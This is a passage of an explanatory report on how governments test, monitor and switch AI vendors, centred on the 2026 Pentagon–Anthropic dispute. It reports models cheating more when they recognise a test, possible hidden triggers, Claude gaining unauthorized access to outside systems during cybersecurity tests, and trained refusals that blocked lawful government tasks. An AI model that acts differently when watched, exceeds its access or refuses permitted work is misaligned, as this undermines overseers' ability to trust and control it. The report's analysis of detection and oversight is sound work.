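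Outside bodies are unlikely to know how a particular state treats seasonal income or which memos a logistics office writes. The buyer therefore has to test the model on the specific job it will do, even if the vendor and an independent body have both tested it thoroughly.

### What a buyer can learn without the weights

A buyer can still run regression tests on its own private cases, but it should replace some of the cases each time. If it runs the retired cases and their replacements on both versions of the model, it can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

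With a hosted model, every test request goes to the vendor's servers. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on those requests, but a cautious agency would still keep some test cases that it has never sent to anyone.

The buyer can also make its tests harder to recognize. A benefits office could take closed cases that experts have rechecked and send them through its normal software, mixed in with the day's claims. It could then send the same cases again, labeled as a test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that in Fable 5.2's cheating rate, 34 versus 7 percent, the office would need about 27 labeled and 27 unlabeled runs. Detecting a difference between 5 and 3 percent would take nearly 1,200 of each. Even if the office found no difference, the model might have treated both sets as tests.

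A buyer without access to a model's weights can't read the model's internal signals or rule out a hidden trigger that doesn't appear in the buyer's tests. For both, the buyer depends on the vendor or on an evaluator with deeper access.

### Can field records make up for weak tests?

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to guess whether a test resembles the work. They are good for finding common mistakes. If a chatbot starts getting one travel claim in 20 wrong, a modest random sample of its records will show it, even if the benchmark does not.

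Incidents can also correct overconfidence in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents disclosed that summer. However, those incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that affected real systems, not during ordinary customer use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. An agency has far fewer records to search, and it can't search the vendor's.

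The mathematics of rare events is also discouraging. If an agency has used a model $n$ times without recording a serious failure, and would notice a failure with probability $d$, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about

$$r_{max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

Suppose a new version arrives every 57 days, as with Claude Opus in 2026, and the agency counts only the current version's record. An office that uses the model 1,000 times a day and notices every failure could rule out a failure rate above 1 in 19,000 before the next version arrives. For a targeting tool that officers use ten times a day, they could rule out only a rate above 1 in 190, or 1 in 95 if they notice half of its failures. These limits also depend on future use resembling past use, and a tool's peacetime record is weak evidence of how it will perform in the first week of a war.

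Near misses help somewhat, since officers will reject bad recommendations more often than those recommendations will cause disasters. A military that logged every rejection and the reason for it would learn about a targeting model's weaknesses much sooner. But it couldn't show from those logs that disastrous mistakes were rare enough to accept, so it would have to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

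## How hard is it for a government to change or leave its AI vendor?

An agency that is unhappy with a hosted model can ask the vendor to change it, but if the vendor refuses or can't, the agency has to find another model. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that makes switching very costly or slow. Governments have had this problem with older systems such as the F-35 and Horizon. The fullest test so far of lock-in with AI came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense set out to remove Anthropic's models from its classified networks.

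### What ties an agency to its vendor

The most obvious obstacle to leaving a vendor is losing the model. The vendor of a hosted model keeps the weights, so an agency that leaves has to start again with a model that makes different mistakes.

The data rights in a contract determine what data an agency can take to a new vendor. Officials who ran some of the more established AI projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. A navy that owns its sonar images and labels can have another company train a new mine detector. If the old contractor owns them, the navy must pay for the labeling again and may be unable to replace images from past missions. An agency may also need rights to a model's outputs. FEMA could not share its storm-damage assessments with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained certain rights when it awarded the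 contract.

Other ties to a vendor have little to do with ownership. An agency may own the instructions it sends to a model, but its staff wrote them by trial and error to suit that model, and the instructions may work badly with another. Staff also learn which of a model's answers to distrust, and that knowledge is no use with a new model.

| What the agency depends on | Can data rights solve the problem? |
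|---|---|
| Weights of a hosted model | Only if the vendor will license a copy, which is unlikely for its best models |
| Training images and labels | Yes, if the contract covers them and the format is usable |
| Logs and outputs | Yes |
| Instructions and connecting software | Partly, since the agency can keep them but may have to rewrite them |
| Staff experience | No |
| Security approvals and test results | Partly, since the agency can reuse some evidence but must test the new model |

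Buying a replacement also takes time. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years to award. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 13 versions of Claude Opus in that time.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Claude was the first advanced commercial model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, but its classified work still depended on Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later called relying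 on one model a mistake, whether or not there had been a dispute, because any vendor could fall behind its rivals.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one.

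On February 24, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

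Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and signed it on March 3. The government usually reserves that label for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

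### What users said about replacing it

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that one official conceded that replacing Anthropic quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

About two weeks after the formal designation, Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which Air Force Times published. Some staff were delaying the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made for searching large amounts of data, and in some cases staff had gone back to searching by hand in Excel. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude's programming tool, and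 one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

The chief executive of one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. One agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the remaining classified work would move by the end of September. If the six-month phase-out began on March 3, it was a week past its deadline with about a tenth of the work still to move.

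Michael didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. It could be systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10 percent could include the hardest cases. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military had freed itself from Claude, but the reports they cite about difficulty removing it date from March.

Some of a model's work also remains after the model is removed. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that one of the department's two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

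### Did anyone re-test the replacements?

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). No results appear to be public, including any comparison of Claude and the new models on the same cases, or any count of the cases that Claude gets right and the new models get wrong.

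The public evidence is about what users prefer. Michael said people who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Service members and their contractors can judge whether a tool is pleasant to use, but they are unlikely to notice if a new one misses one more target in fifty than the old one did.

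The Maven work moved in about six months or less, well under the 12 to 18 months the contractor had estimated. Palantir may have needed to change less than people feared, or the department may have reused old approvals for the platform around the model. The department could also have shortened the tests. Without the test records, outsiders can't tell whether the migration was well run or rushed.

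### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government's views on AI. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but it then conceded that the company could not access the deployed model and that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also said that the department was free to choose another vendor, so her ruling concerned the punishment, not the decision to leave.

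On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, these had more than once stopped government users from carrying out tasks, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

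The judges divided over what counts as a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority looked at what Anthropic does and not why it does it, so the law could apply to a company with no hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive acts of subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in a narrow reading of the law.

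Seventeen former senior officials have asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argue that the national security reason was a pretext, since the department announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own request on October 13, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

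The president told civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but MeriTalk reported that by April a court order had let them continue while the case went on. In June many of them wanted Anthropic's newest model and were waiting for the White House to say whether they could have it (Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). An agency that had removed Claude within days might have paid once to switch away and again to switch back.

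### Whose intentions does a usage limit serve?

A vendor's limit on a model helps keep the model aligned when it stops an official from using the model illegally, because the law outranks an operator's wishes. But if the limit blocks a lawful operation, the vendor is overriding the government, even if its motives are good.

The government argues that it should have authority over how its AI is used, because voters elect the president and Congress but not software companies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". If a vendor could forbid one lawful use, another could forbid a different one, and an officer would have to plan operations around several companies' principles.

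Anthropic made two different arguments for its limits. On autonomous weapons, it mainly argued that Claude was not reliable enough. The government can check that claim, as it could check a manufacturer's warning about the load a crane can lift. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests of such weapons, so if the department follows its own rules, an unreliable model should fail those tests whatever the contract says. The vendor's limit matters mainly if officials waive or rush the tests.

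Anthropic argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, and a model could combine them into a detailed account of that person's life. Most voters might object to this, and the company's limit would then be closer than the law to what the public wants, but a company can only guess at that. The former officials made the stronger point that the department had not explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could carry it out lawfully. Congress could settle the question with a statute that would bind every vendor and every later administration until Congress changed it.

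How a vendor imposes a limit also matters. The government can read a contract clause before it buys and go elsewhere if it objects, but a refusal trained into a model may surprise it mid-operation. The two courts emphasized different kinds of limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two disputed limits on the government version of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The California order also describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but those came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

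Anthropic therefore had no way to stop a mission. It did have some future influence, because the department would soon need a newer version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). That influence depends on lock-in, because if the department had already tested a second model for the same work, it could have declined Anthropic's terms without any designation.

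Changing vendor doesn't remove the problem either, because each replacement model refuses and complies in ways it learned from its own developer's training. The department's January 2026 strategy requires "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, but the clause doesn't change what a model has learned. The department needs to test each replacement with lawful requests it should carry out and unlawful ones it should refuse.

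### Contract terms

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, is meant to prevent lock-in before an agency signs a contract. According to GAO's summary, agencies should encourage bids that offer knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. Their contracts should cover government data, intellectual property and lock-in. An agency that decides not to extend a contract should work with the vendor to carry out its terms on rights and data. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, so it would not have helped with Claude on classified networks.

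Good contract terms for a benefits chatbot would let the agency export its instructions, logs, labeled cases and test results in a format that another vendor can read. They would also require the old vendor to keep its service running while staff test the new one. If each service costs $100,000 a month, a three-month overlap adds $300,000. The agency also has to run a trial export each year and load the files into a rival's system, because otherwise it may find out during a dispute that they are incomplete.

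GAO found in September 2025 that the Department of Defense had reported lower readiness and higher sustainment costs for weapons when it had not acquired, or could not acquire, the data rights it needed. An agency has the most bargaining power before it awards a contract, when several companies still want the work, but it also knows least then about what it will need. The intelligence agency that runs part of Maven held a two-day meeting on this subject for lawyers, program staff and buyers, and its officials still wanted more training afterwards.

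The lesson from weapons applies best to models that the government pays a company to build. The government's rights depend partly on who funded the work, and the developers of the big language models mostly funded their own work. Another firm can make an aircraft part if it has the technical data. The equivalent for Claude or ChatGPT would be the weights, which the government is unlikely to obtain through an ordinary procurement clause.

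### Modular interfaces

The parts of a modular system connect in a standard way, so an agency can replace one without rebuilding the others. The January strategy requires the department to enforce this approach. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts that vendors will face more pressure to disclose enough about their interfaces for other companies to connect without going through the main contractor. Starting with the fiscal 2028 budget, the department's acquisition portfolios must also set aside money for rapid upgrades, including replacing components.

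In practice, an agency puts a layer of software between its applications and the model, so that when it changes models, it rewrites that layer instead of every application. Someone has to update the layer whenever a vendor changes a setting, and staff may have to give up features that only one model offers. The layer also can't make the new model answer like the old one. For example, it may correctly pass along a request for a list of damaged bridges, but the new model may leave two bridges off the list.

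If Michael's account of the move is right, Palantir replaced the model in Maven and kept the platform, which is modest evidence that the approach works. But Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns that platform, although public money helped develop it. The move reduced the department's dependence on Anthropic but not on Palantir. To avoid depending on Palantir, the department would need to own the layer or have the right to give it to another contractor.

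### Several vendors at once

The department now plans to use several companies' models on its classified networks, as it already does on GenAI.mil. Michael says this is because the leading model changes every month or even every week. A senior official at the General Services Administration gave GAO a similar reason, comparing today's vendors to the search engines of the early 2000s and warning agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista.

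Each model needs its own tests. In the earlier example, an agency with 20 uses for a model needed 1,265 hours of expert time to check one new version. Four models would need 5,060 hours. If each vendor released a new version every 57 days and the agency checked them all, the work would take about 32,000 hours a year, enough to occupy about 18 people full time. When a test question has only one right answer, experts can reuse that answer for every model, but they have to read each model's memos separately.

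An agency could reduce its testing work by choosing a main model and one standby for each important use. Testing two models takes 2,530 hours per round, and the agency could test the standby less often. It should also send the standby a small share of real work, because an untested connection to a second vendor gives little protection.

The agency also has to decide who chooses among the models. If caseworkers pick whichever they like, two families with identical claims could get different decisions. Using one approved model at a time, with the standby in reserve, makes decisions about benefits or targeting fairer and easier to investigate. Staff who draft memos can choose for themselves.

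Having more vendors protects an agency less if they could become unavailable for the same reason. If each of two vendors has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both is 1 percent if the causes are unrelated, but higher if one event could affect both. For example, both models could run on the same cloud, or both companies could object to the same use. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and some employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the 2026 appeal.

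### Models the buyer can keep

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so an agency can download a copy and run it on its own computers. The vendor can't withdraw that copy, change it or see what the agency does with it. The agency can also hire any competent company to fine-tune the model. However, some developers' licenses restrict how people may use the published weights.

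An agency that runs a downloaded model itself takes on most of the work that a hosted vendor would do. It needs hardware, engineers who can keep the service running and secure, and a way to check the downloaded files for hidden triggers. It also has to fine-tune the model or pay someone to do it, and decide when to switch to a newer model. An office with a few hundred requests a day might pay for powerful computers that sit idle most of the time. A large department could spread the cost across many offices, which would also give it a reason to keep the engineers it hires.

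An open-weight model may be less capable than the best hosted ones. This is a serious drawback for finding flaws in software but a small one for sorting letters or extracting dates from forms, where an agency can measure whether the model is good enough. An agency could sensibly keep an open-weight model as a standby. If its hosted vendor left or the government expelled the vendor, the agency could continue its essential work on a model it had already tested while it took the time to choose a better replacement.
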